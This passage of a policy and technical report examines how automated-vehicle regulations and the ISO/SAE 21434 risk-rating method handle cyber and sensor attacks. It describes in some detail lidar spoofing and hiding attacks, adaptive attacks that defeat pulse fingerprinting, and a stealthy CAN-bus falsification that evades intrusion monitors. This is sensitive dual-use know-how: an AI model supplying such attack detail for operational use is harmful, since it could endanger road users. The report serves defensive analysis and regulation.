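According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's cybersecurity working group reviewed the GTR's cybersecurity requirements in April 2026 and still had the review on its agenda in September, after the forum had adopted the rules. Draft terms of reference would have the group continue this work until November 2029. The group also maintains recommendations on cybersecurity and software updates. These recommendations matter for countries such as the United States that can use the GTR but don't apply Regulation No. 155.

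A separate group will develop the new rules further. It first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and is due to deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its planned topics include connectivity, remote assistance and end-to-end systems, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the work list has no item on attacks against sensors. Japan has warned that end-to-end systems make the root cause of an accident difficult to analyse. That would also make it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary perception error.

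### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 should enter into force about 30 January 2027, so in early December 2026 authorities cannot yet grant approvals under it. In its formal notice to the treaty's parties, dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. Connected Automated Driving wrote on 8 July 2026 that the new regulation would probably enter into force in about a month, which is not correct for Regulation No. 185.

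Even then, the regulation may not apply everywhere at once, because a country that accepts it can notify the UN that it won't begin applying it on that date.

The June vote established the GTR as a global regulation, but the GTR has no direct effect on manufacturers. Each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law. A party that cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

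WP.29 was due to consider the guidance document in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation, which relies heavily on authorities' judgement, may be in force for about two months before the guidance is adopted, leaving authorities with only a draft on how to apply it.

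### Which cyber incidents manufacturers must report

After approval, manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends. Vehicles also record operational data around safety-related events, which helps investigators find the cause.

A proposal prepared for the drafting group's July 2026 session would change the draft guidance's description of which cybersecurity incidents belong in these reports. It would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" and delete "ADS control channel manipulated", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

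Under the new wording, a manufacturer would report a threat to a control unit before anyone had exploited it. That should give authorities earlier warning, but it could produce many reports about minor software flaws. Deleting the control channel is harder to justify, because an attacker who sends false instructions through a legitimate remote connection may manipulate the driving system without compromising any control unit.

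The new wording also fits sensor attacks poorly. A laser that makes a lidar detect a phantom obstacle leaves the ECU and its software intact, and a doctored sign changes nothing in the vehicle. The manufacturer has to report a serious crash caused by such an attack anyway, but if the car only brakes hard on an empty road, the incident may never be reported to the authority as a suspected attack.

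The proposal would also align reporting with Regulation No. 155 where a country applies that regulation. This would avoid conflicting procedures, but Regulation No. 155 requires a minimum of only one monitoring report a year. The guidance would need to make clear that an attack with immediate safety consequences must be reported without waiting for the annual report.

Monitoring could in principle reveal attacks that cause no crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. Given a random crash and a random normal drive, the best indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, would score the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.883). An indicator like this can flag a dangerous moment but can't show whether an attacker caused it. To establish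 that, the manufacturer would need raw sensor data or other evidence of interference.

### Operators who can end automated driving

Regulation No. 185 allows a fleet operator to end automated driving remotely. This is useful if a car behaves dangerously, but an attacker who breaks into the operator's computers could misuse this function without attacking the car's sensors.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity working group decided that the United Kingdom's proposal to cover this risk through Annex 5 of Regulation No. 155 needed further development. Even if the UN adopts the proposal, telling operators what minimum security their workstations need doesn't ensure that they provide it.

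A British paper from October 2026 separates remote termination from three other kinds of remote support. In fleet management, staff observe the vehicles. In remote assistance, they give the automated system information while it continues to drive. In remote driving, a person drives the vehicle from elsewhere. An attack on each would have different consequences. False information from remote assistance might lead a car onto the wrong route, while a compromised remote-driving link could let the attacker control the car directly.

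Remote termination disables the automated driving features until the operator withdraws the instruction. The danger depends mainly on where the cars stop and how many stop at once. Canada has proposed listing a stop in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking space as possible resting positions. All three could meet the definition of a mitigated risk condition, but a hundred taxis stopped in their lanes would block a city's traffic and ambulances.

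The guidance does not yet deal with this problem. A July 2026 revision of its text on failed attempts to reach a mitigated risk condition dropped the provisions on the chosen stopping place. The drafting group postponed the question of what to do when a car stops somewhere that contributes to a collision. The United Kingdom has suggested considering requirements for when a vehicle expects remote support but doesn't receive it. These would cover both jamming and ordinary network failures.

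### European rules

UN Regulation No. 157 is the older international rule for automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. It requires that cyber attacks not impair the system. This seems broad enough to include an attack that blinds a camera, but manufacturers demonstrate that they meet the requirement by complying with Regulation No. 155, whose threat list doesn't clearly cover such an attack.

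EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the EU's own requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Regulation No. 155 also applies in the EU and supplies most of the detail on cyber threats. An earlier draft by the European Commission (2021), written for urban shuttles, required manufacturers to document, among other items, protection against "simple unauthorised activation" and intervention. That would address tampering with the controls by a passenger or passer-by, which is a real risk in a vehicle without staff but much easier to deal with than a laser attack or a forged V2X message.

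### China's prescribed tests

China's rules come closest to an ordinary technical standard. GB 44495-2024, its mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity, combines an audited management system with technical requirements and test methods. The technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. For example, vehicles must check the certificates of V2X senders and recognise denial-of-service attacks. The standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

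Results from prescribed tests are easier to compare than results under Regulation No. 155, where the manufacturer proposes the methods. Prescribed tests also focus on the attacks that the standard's drafters had in mind. None of the four headings concerns sensors or perception, so a car could pass without any test of laser attacks on its lidar.

A newer standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. China published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions.

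The rules also specify how a Level 3 car must stop if the person inside fails to take over. The system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it must also switch on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate it until the powertrain has been restarted. Similar rules apply to Level 4 systems, which may also stop in a safe area.

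These rules would limit the harm from an attack that the car detects. An attacker who blinds several sensors may force the car to stop, but it should try to leave the traffic lane first. The rules don't help if the car accepts false data as genuine, because nothing then triggers the manoeuvre.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal safety standard on vehicle cybersecurity. NHTSA's voluntary best practices from 2022 recommend that manufacturers consider attacks that Annex 5 omits, including altered road signs, spoofed lidar and radar, and blinded cameras. A manufacturer can ignore these recommendations and still certify its vehicle.

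NHTSA requested public comments on the draft GTR in January 2026. It asked about technical merit, conflicts with US standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data, but did not ask a separate question about cybersecurity. The law firm Covington (2026) counts more than sixty comments, most of them supportive. The US delegation then voted for the GTR, but NHTSA would have to issue its own rules to give it legal force.

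Requiring a safety case could be difficult in the US, where safety standards have to be objective enough for manufacturers to certify compliance themselves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case doesn't fit this model and suggests putting documentation and reporting duties in a different type of regulation. This might solve the legal problem, but NHTSA would still need a way to judge whether a manufacturer's argument about attacks is sound.

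NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The 15 possible chapters include ones on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, but none is devoted to cybersecurity. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles, noting that few companies seemed likely to join.

Congress was considering several bills in mid-2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and allow developers to remove manual controls. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, would create federal safety requirements for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles.

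For now, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. In May 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into the automated driving company Avride after crashes in Texas. Crash reports could also help NHTSA detect attacks if they included the relevant details. Consumer Reports wants them to record whether a system had failed, whether it was outside its operational design domain and whether anyone was assisting it remotely. A field for suspected interference would clearly improve them too.

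The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. Its safety benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, much as in the UN rules, and it leaves most technical detail to regulations. The Act also provides for licensing operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board. A licence could therefore impose security duties directly on a fleet operator, whereas the British proposal at the UN reaches operators only through the manufacturer.

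The table compares what each regime demands against the four attack classes.

| Regime | Sensor attacks | Forged messages | Altered objects | Network intrusion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and the GTR | General driving duties; R155 ambiguous | General driving duties; R155 where applied | General driving duties | Mainly R155 where applied | No. 185 due in force around 30 January 2027; GTR needs national rules |
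| UN Regulation No. 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 | R155, ambiguous | R155 | No entry in R155 | R155 | In force |
| China: GB 44495-2024 and GB 44721:2026 | No dedicated heading; safe stop | Technical requirements and tests | No dedicated heading | Technical requirements and tests | GB 44495 applies to new types; GB 44721 from July 2027 |
| United States | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | No federal cybersecurity standard; bills pending in mid-2026 |
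| UK Automated Vehicles Act | General safety test | General safety test | General safety test | General safety test | Law since 2024; detail left to regulations |

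## How manufacturers rate which attacks matter

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to rate the risks to their vehicles but lets them choose the method. They usually choose *ISO/SAE 21434* (SAE International, 2021). Greiner, Massierer and colleagues call it the industry's leading standard for security engineering in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022). According to its scope statement, the standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, so an altered stop sign is again at the edge of what the rules cover.

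The core of the standard is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which manufacturers rate each attack by its impact and feasibility.

### From an asset to a risk value

A TARA starts with assets, the parts or data of a vehicle whose confidentiality, integrity or availability an attacker could violate. One asset is the list of detected objects that the perception software passes to the planner. Analysts then describe damage scenarios, which are harms to road users, such as the car running a stop sign and hitting a cyclist. A threat scenario is the violation that leads to the harm, such as the stop sign missing from the list of objects. An attack path is the sequence of steps that causes the violation. In this example, someone puts a sticker on the sign, the camera records the altered sign accurately, and the detector fails to recognize it.

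The analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one.

Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. For a major impact, each value is one lower. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example with a supplier) or retain it. If it retains a risk because of certain assumptions, it records them as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor later.

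The standard lets companies choose how to rate feasibility, and an annex gives three example methods. The simplest rates an attack only by the attacker's route: high over a network, medium from an adjacent position, low if it needs local access, and very low if it needs physical access. Another uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The most detailed estimates the attacker's effort, known as attack potential. Blossey and Schülting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, found that many instead use HEAVENS, an older method, and questioned whether its ratings are equivalent.

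### Five factors and their points

The attack-potential method adds up points for five factors. A higher total means an attack takes more effort and is therefore less feasible. Breier and Hou (2026) give the standard's example values in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
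| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

An attack with a total of up to 13 points has high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also sets the threshold for very low feasibility at 25 points.

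Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. It also has the largest jump in points of any factor. An attack that takes five weeks gets 13 points more than one that takes four, and this difference alone can change the rating by two levels.

### Two illustrative ratings

The following two ratings are illustrative and don't come from any manufacturer. Both are based on the assumption that the attacker copies a published method and the impact is severe.

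| Factor | Sticker on a stop sign | Laser spoofing of the lidar on a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a week: 1 | up to a month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | bespoke: 7 |
| Total | 5 | 27 |
| Feasibility | high | very low |
| Risk value | 5 | 2 |

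The sign stands unguarded by a public road, while the laser has to stay on a small, moving sensor. These differences and the equipment needed account for most of the gap between the two attacks.

Neither rating is stable. If the sticker only works when the attacker knows how this car's detector works internally, and the manufacturer keeps that strictly confidential, the total rises by 11 points to 16 and feasibility falls to medium. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated published camera attacks with an adapted version of the method and put one sticker attack at low. They assumed a team of experts with full knowledge of the model, which comes to 20 points on their scale even though they left out elapsed time. Their rating is for the people who invented the attack, whereas the rating in the table above is for someone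 who copies it.

An attack with a low total may still fail, because the five factors measure only effort. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that a cheap sticker may fool the detector at long range without making the car miss its stop. An analyst who rates the whole path to the collision should therefore estimate the effort needed to make the car miss its stop, which may include a better sticker and more time.

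If the laser attacker targets cars waiting at a traffic light, aiming becomes much easier, so the window of opportunity changes from difficult to easy. The total falls to 18 and feasibility rises to medium. If the impact remains severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 4. But the impact may not remain severe. A phantom obstacle in front of a stationary car mostly blocks traffic, whereas hiding a pedestrian from a car about to pull away could kill someone, so the analysts would have to rate these as separate damage scenarios.

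In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly act on risk values of 3 and above. The manufacturer in this example would have to address the laser at the traffic light but could accept the one aimed at moving cars. Official testers sample mainly from the risks the manufacturer rated high, so whether anyone tests a car's lidar against lasers may depend on a single judgement about how long somebody can keep a beam on the car. The manufacturer makes that judgement and also pays for the extra defences and tests that a higher rating brings.

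### One attack with four ratings

Breier and Hou show the same instability for attacks on vehicle hardware. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit while it checks whether its software is genuine. The first attacker to do this needs up to six months, and the attack scores 27 points, which rates its feasibility as very low. Once somebody has published the method, the same attack on the same unit scores 11 (high) for an owner attacking their own car, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee with limited access to the car, and 21 (low) for a stranger who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed.

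The other two example methods, the route-based method and the CVSS method, avoid this problem, but they always rate an attack that needs physical access as very low, which is worse. The CVSS method multiplies four values and rates any result up to 1.05 as very low, and an attack that needs physical access can score at most 0.91. Both methods therefore give the same rating to reading a key shared by the whole fleet through an open debug port and to extracting a key from a well-tested secure chip.

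The route-based method also fits sensor attacks badly, because someone who points a laser at a lidar or puts a sticker on a sign never touches the car. One analyst might treat such an attack as physical access and rate its feasibility very low, while another might treat it as adjacent access and rate it medium. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their reference values because it needs a separate interpretation of feasibility.

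One proposal for hardware attacks is that manufacturers rate the attacker who repeats an attack rather than the one who first develops it, and assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has. Manufacturers would credit a component with resisting an attack only once there is evidence that it does. That evidence could be a recorded argument, documents from an evaluation, or test results, depending on the attack's impact and on whether it spreads beyond one vehicle or defeats a central safeguard.

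They checked the proposal against ten published attacks. If each attack is assumed to have at least a major impact, the proposal would have required test results for eight and documents for the other two. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so this check can't show whether the proposal would also require expensive tests of components that are already secure.

The principle would also suit sensor attacks. A manufacturer that rates laser spoofing as very low is claiming that aiming is hard or that its lidar resists false pulses. An approval authority could ask for the measurements behind that claim, which would make it harder to exclude an attack from the tests by rating it low.

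### Attacks that the vehicle doesn't notice

None of the five factors covers detection. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) shows why this matters with a simulated attack on a lane-keeping system. The attacker already has access to the CAN bus and can alter one signal, the car's reported position in its lane. The attacker records normal CAN traffic, learns how the signal usually behaves, and then falsifies it gradually enough to look normal. The controller steers to correct a deviation that doesn't exist.

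The simulated car drifted 1.25 metres from its intended path, beyond the 0.9-metre limit for staying in its lane, and was out of the lane for 9.21 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. Seven intrusion monitors were each set to a 1% false alarm rate, and none flagged more than 2.4% of the altered data. The best monitor flagged between 66% and 100% of the altered data in four cruder attacks that also pushed the car out of its lane.

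Earlier attacks of this kind required confidential design data about the vehicle. On the standard's scale, ud din and Ahmed give such an attack 21 points, or low feasibility. Their own version needs no model of the vehicle and gets 8 points, or high feasibility. The two attacks had practically the same effect, so removing the need for inside knowledge raised the risk value from 3 to 5.

The 8 points somewhat understate the difficulty of the attack. It requires a position between the sensor and the steering controller, and ud din and Ahmed rate the window of opportunity as moderate. If they rated it as difficult, as Breier and Hou assume for a stranger who tampers with a control unit, the total would be 14 and the rating medium. The attack was also tested on a simulated 380-kilogram electric car travelling at 20 km/h. The result still shows that analysts can't dismiss stealthy attacks just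 because the design data are secret.

The standard's matrix gives the stealthy attack and the four cruder ones the same risk value of 5. To separate them, ud din and Ahmed multiply the product of impact and feasibility by the share of altered data that the best monitor misses:

*R* = 1 + *I* × *F* × *E*

Here *I* is impact, *F* is feasibility and *E* is the share missed. The stealthy attack now scores 4.91, while the cruder ones score between 1.00 and 2.35.

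This is a better way to compare attacks, but it assumes that detecting an attack prevents harm. When the simulated attacker blocked the position signal, a monitor noticed immediately, and the formula gives this attack the lowest possible risk, 1.00. The car still left its lane for about a second. An alarm reduces harm only if the vehicle can respond in time, so how much detection lowers the risk score should depend on tests of the response as well as of the monitor.

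### Ratings without a driver

Engineers in functional safety, which deals with faults rather than attacks, also rate controllability, meaning how likely the people involved are to avert the harm. A driverless taxi has no driver to avert it, so a manufacturer shouldn't reuse impact ratings from a driver-assistance system.

TARA+, a method from 2019, adds controllability to the security assessment of automated driving. In *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, Czekster (2025) lists it among the approaches that manufacturers can use alongside the standards and notes that it also considers attacks through altered infrastructure. This makes it relevant to road signs, which don't fit the standard's examples well.

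Without a driver, controllability depends on the vehicle's own fallback, which an attack may also impair. Controllability is low, for example, when an attack blinds the lidar that the car relies on to find a safe stopping place. Analysts should count a fallback towards controllability only if it works without the sensor or message under attack.

### How far assessors agree

Consistent ratings matter because an approval granted in one country can be accepted in others. Greiner and colleagues, writing as suppliers, said within months of the standard's publication that it was weak on realistic and consistent feasibility ratings. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner's team found that analysts differ widely in how they interpret the window of opportunity in particular. A team led by S. H. Kamtam has tried to estimate that factor by simulation instead of expert judgement.

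Nobody seems to have directly measured agreement between raters using the ISO/SAE 21434 scale. Breier and Hou say they haven't tested whether different teams would reach the same results with their method, and leave this to future work. The available measurements come from other fields, and their results conflict.

In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked a set of attacks. Their opinions varied widely, but averaging them gave more consistent results. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, eight people rated threats using a detailed scoring guide after two practice examples. Of their 120 ratings, 111 matched the original rater's severity level.

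The difference suggests that clear instructions help, but the payment study also specified the system design that each person rated. Vehicle analysts have to make their own assumptions about who the attacker is and how much access the attacker has, and the examples above show that these assumptions affect the ratings most. Authorities could make the ratings more comparable, though not necessarily correct, by prescribing a few standard attackers, such as a stranger at the roadside and an owner with unlimited time.

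### Assurance levels

Engineers use a TARA to decide which risks to treat and cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) to decide how thoroughly to do the work. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2025) explains that engineers assign a level to each security goal. Requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. A higher level can mean more kinds of test, deeper analysis or a more independent assessor. In one proposed scheme, CAL1 requires no separate assessment, CAL2 requires an assessor from outside the team, and CAL3 requires one from outside the department.

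In the standard's original example, the impact and the attacker's route determine which of four levels an attack gets. Attacks that need physical access get the lowest levels, CAL1 for a moderate or major impact and CAL2 for a severe one. This repeats the flaw in the route-based feasibility rating, because a manufacturer that treats laser spoofing as physical access may both rate it as barely feasible and examine it with little rigour.

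The draft of ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a supplementary specification, reduces the levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced (GlobalPlatform, *Overview of ISO PAS 8475*, 2025). The draft also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating an attack should have once the defences are in place. For example, a carmaker could require its lidar supplier to reduce the feasibility of spoofing to "low" or below. This part is in an annex and isn't binding.

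The specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is late. In December 2025, Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and in October Breier and Hou described the document as under publication.

Even when it appears, companies may apply the levels differently. Wooderson notes that it is hard to define one scheme for both chip designers and carmakers, and suggests separate profiles for each tier of the supply chain. Wooderson also says the levels could be linked to independent laboratory evaluation, which smartcards already undergo. That would make results more comparable, but these evaluations are slow and expensive.

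### Whether AI makes attacks more feasible

Elapsed time and expertise account for up to 27 points, enough on their own to rate an attack's feasibility as very low. AI agents that find and exploit flaws cheaply could reduce both. Suppose an expert needs up to six months to find an unknown flaw in a car's internet connection, using public information, standard equipment and unlimited access. The total is 23, so feasibility is low. If a proficient person with an AI agent can do it in a week, the total falls to 4 and feasibility becomes high. For a severe impact, that raises the risk value from 3 to 5.

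The same change would affect the laser example less, lowering its total from 27 to 21 and raising its rating only from very low to low. Seventeen of the points are for aiming and equipment, which an agent working on a computer doesn't provide. AI should therefore change ratings most for attacks on software and networks.

Research on cars shows that AI can at least find attack paths. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents construct attack trees, diagrams of the possible routes to a target. In four industrial projects, the system identified 11 critical attack paths that penetration tests then confirmed, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed them. The agents worked from detailed descriptions of the hardware and software, which an outside attacker would often lack,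 so manufacturers have an advantage if they use such tools first.

Manufacturers also have a reason to revisit old ratings. The standard's method estimates how long an attack would take to develop and carry out, based on what experts know when the rating is made, so a score from 2023 may no longer be valid for a car still on the road. An authority could use the annual monitoring report to ask which ratings have changed because of AI.

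## Attacks on lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras

Experiments can test the physical claims behind a sensor attack's feasibility rating. The most detailed experiments are on lidar, where researchers have progressed from fooling a single sensor on a test bench to hiding a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h.

### How a false echo moves a lidar point

Most lidars calculate distance from the speed of light *c* and the echo's delay *t*:

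*d* = *ct*/2

Each nanosecond a lidar pulse takes to return adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. If the lidar is measuring a wall 100 metres away and an attacker's stronger pulse reaches the receiver 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar may place the point 10 metres away instead. If the beam was pointing at open sky, which returns no echo, the false pulse creates a point where there was none.

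A lidar records each point in the direction it was aiming at that moment, so an attacker can only move points closer or farther along the beam. Enough points at the right distances look like an object. An attacker can hide a real object by scattering its points at random or by moving them so close that the lidar discards them. Strong continuous light can also blind the receiver, but this takes a lot of power. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that blinding hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds in a 2017 experiment.

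### False objects

The first published attack, from 2015, sent the lidar's own pulses back to it. This requires no knowledge of how the lidar scans, but the false object can't appear closer than the attacker's device. Later attackers synchronised their pulses with the lidar's scan, which removed that limit.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Yulong Cao and colleagues, used about 60 false lidar points. These were far too few to look like a car, so the team arranged them to exploit weaknesses in the neural network that interprets lidar data. Baidu's Apollo driving software then detected a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives a success rate of 75%. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception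 in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Jiachen Sun and colleagues raised the number of points to 200 and no longer needed to know how the network worked internally.

Both teams tested the same older 16-channel lidar, which fires in a fixed sequence. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues compared nine lidars and found this one unusually easy to attack. Of the seven on which they measured injection, it was the only one that let them place a chosen pattern. They injected more than 6,000 points into its view, and depicting a nearby car takes only about 2,000, so they could draw a complete car without exploiting any weakness in the software. Points typically landed within about 10 centimetres of the intended distance, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans.

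Many newer lidars randomize their firing times to avoid interfering with each other. An attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave, so the false points land at the wrong distances. Sato and colleagues put the typical error at 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the product. Under the formula above, the firing intervals they measured give only about half that error, so the real protection may be weaker than in their simulations.

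In those simulations, a false car fooled five detectors in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing. Random timing reduced the average success rate to between 16% and 34%. The result also depended heavily on the training data. One detector design accepted the false car 10% of the time after training on Apollo's data and 100% of the time after training on the public nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version had learned to recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect real cars that are mostly hidden but also makes false cars easy to create. An approval authority therefore can't judge a lidar's resistance to false objects separately from the software that interprets its data.

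### Hiding real objects

An attacker can hide objects from a lidar without knowing when it fires, so randomizing when it fires doesn't prevent the attack. Sato and colleagues flooded the receiver with pulses so that a false pulse coincided with nearly every measurement, which scattered the points at random. In a test with real vehicles, Apollo's detector failed to detect five cars for more than ten seconds.

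One newer lidar lost only 28 points, but the team had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, so the result doesn't show that the lidar resists the attack.

The researchers then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten runs with each of three lidars, one of which used random timing. When it began at 10 metres, there was at most one crash in ten, presumably because the car had already registered the obstacle.

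A fourth lidar, which used pulse fingerprinting, prevented every crash. It sends two pulses with a varying gap between them and ignores echoes without the expected gap. The attack still fooled Apollo's detector in up to 32% of cases, but not consistently enough to cause a collision. Fingerprinting reduced the success of false-object attacks by only 3% on average, because about a hundred false points still matched the gap by chance, which was enough to fool most detectors.

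### Tests on a moving car

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, published by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, presented an adaptive attack that overcame fingerprinting's protection against hidden objects. The attack uses some knowledge of the lidar's scan to concentrate its pulses where they are needed. In a stationary outdoor test, it hid a real car 12 metres away in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. The target was the same lidar model that had prevented every crash in the earlier simulations.

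They also tested both attacks on a private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood two metres outside the lane for safety. A roadside device tracked the lidar and began the attack from about 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, assuming that a "successful" attack means a missed detection. The figures without an attack come from separate runs.

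| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without fingerprinting: missed under attack | Missed without attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: missed under adaptive attack | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
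| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack hid the pedestrian from the first lidar almost completely until the pedestrian was about 20 metres away. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about that distance to stop.

The evidence against the fingerprinted lidar is weaker than the attack's success rates suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. A car that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds, left before it must brake. A fast system might react in that time, but the detector was unreliable at this distance even without the attack.

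Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with the open-source software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but when the team flooded its lidar, it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped from 15 km/h for a wall that didn't exist and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. This vehicle used an older lidar with a predictable scan. The team demonstrated the aiming at 60 km/h and the crash at 5 km/h, but not both in the same test.

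Researchers still disagree about how practical these attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which examines malware hidden inside a lidar, describes spoofing from outside as difficult to sustain against moving targets because it needs precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact. The flooding attack needs no exact timing, and the road tests show that a machine can do the aiming, at least on a straight, flat road when the attacker knows the lidar's height. In the example rating of a laser attack on a moving car, the window of opportunity was rated "difficult", which contributed 10 of the 27 points. Rating it "moderate" would lower the total to 21 and raise feasibility from very low to low.

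### Better defences for lidar

Sending more pulses per measurement would improve fingerprinting, but eye safety limits the total laser power. With *N* pulses, each can have only 1/*N* of the power, which reduces the lidar's range to roughly 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value. Using four pulses would roughly halve the range.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this drawback by keeping two pulses and varying their relative strength as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their power, so a genuine echo preserves the ratio of their strengths. An attacker's flood of pulses may match the gap by chance but is much less likely to match the ratio too. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73% of measurements under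 attack, compared with none without it.

The strength check is promising but preliminary. Nonaka and colleagues applied it to recorded data, and it has not yet run on the chip in real time. They tested it only against the older flooding attack, not the adaptive one, and say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defences.

Another approach is to recover the real echoes after the attack has swamped them. A lidar normally keeps only the strongest peak from each measurement. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) keep the whole signal and make use of the several measurements that many lidars take at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pattern in all the receivers, while real echoes vary with the objects that reflect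 them. A neural network learns to remove the shared pattern.

The method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. Without it, the detectors found almost none of them. The method needs signals that lidars usually discard, and Yoshida and colleagues ran it at about 32 scans per second on a high-end graphics processor. A manufacturer would have to show that the car's own computer can run the method fast enough.

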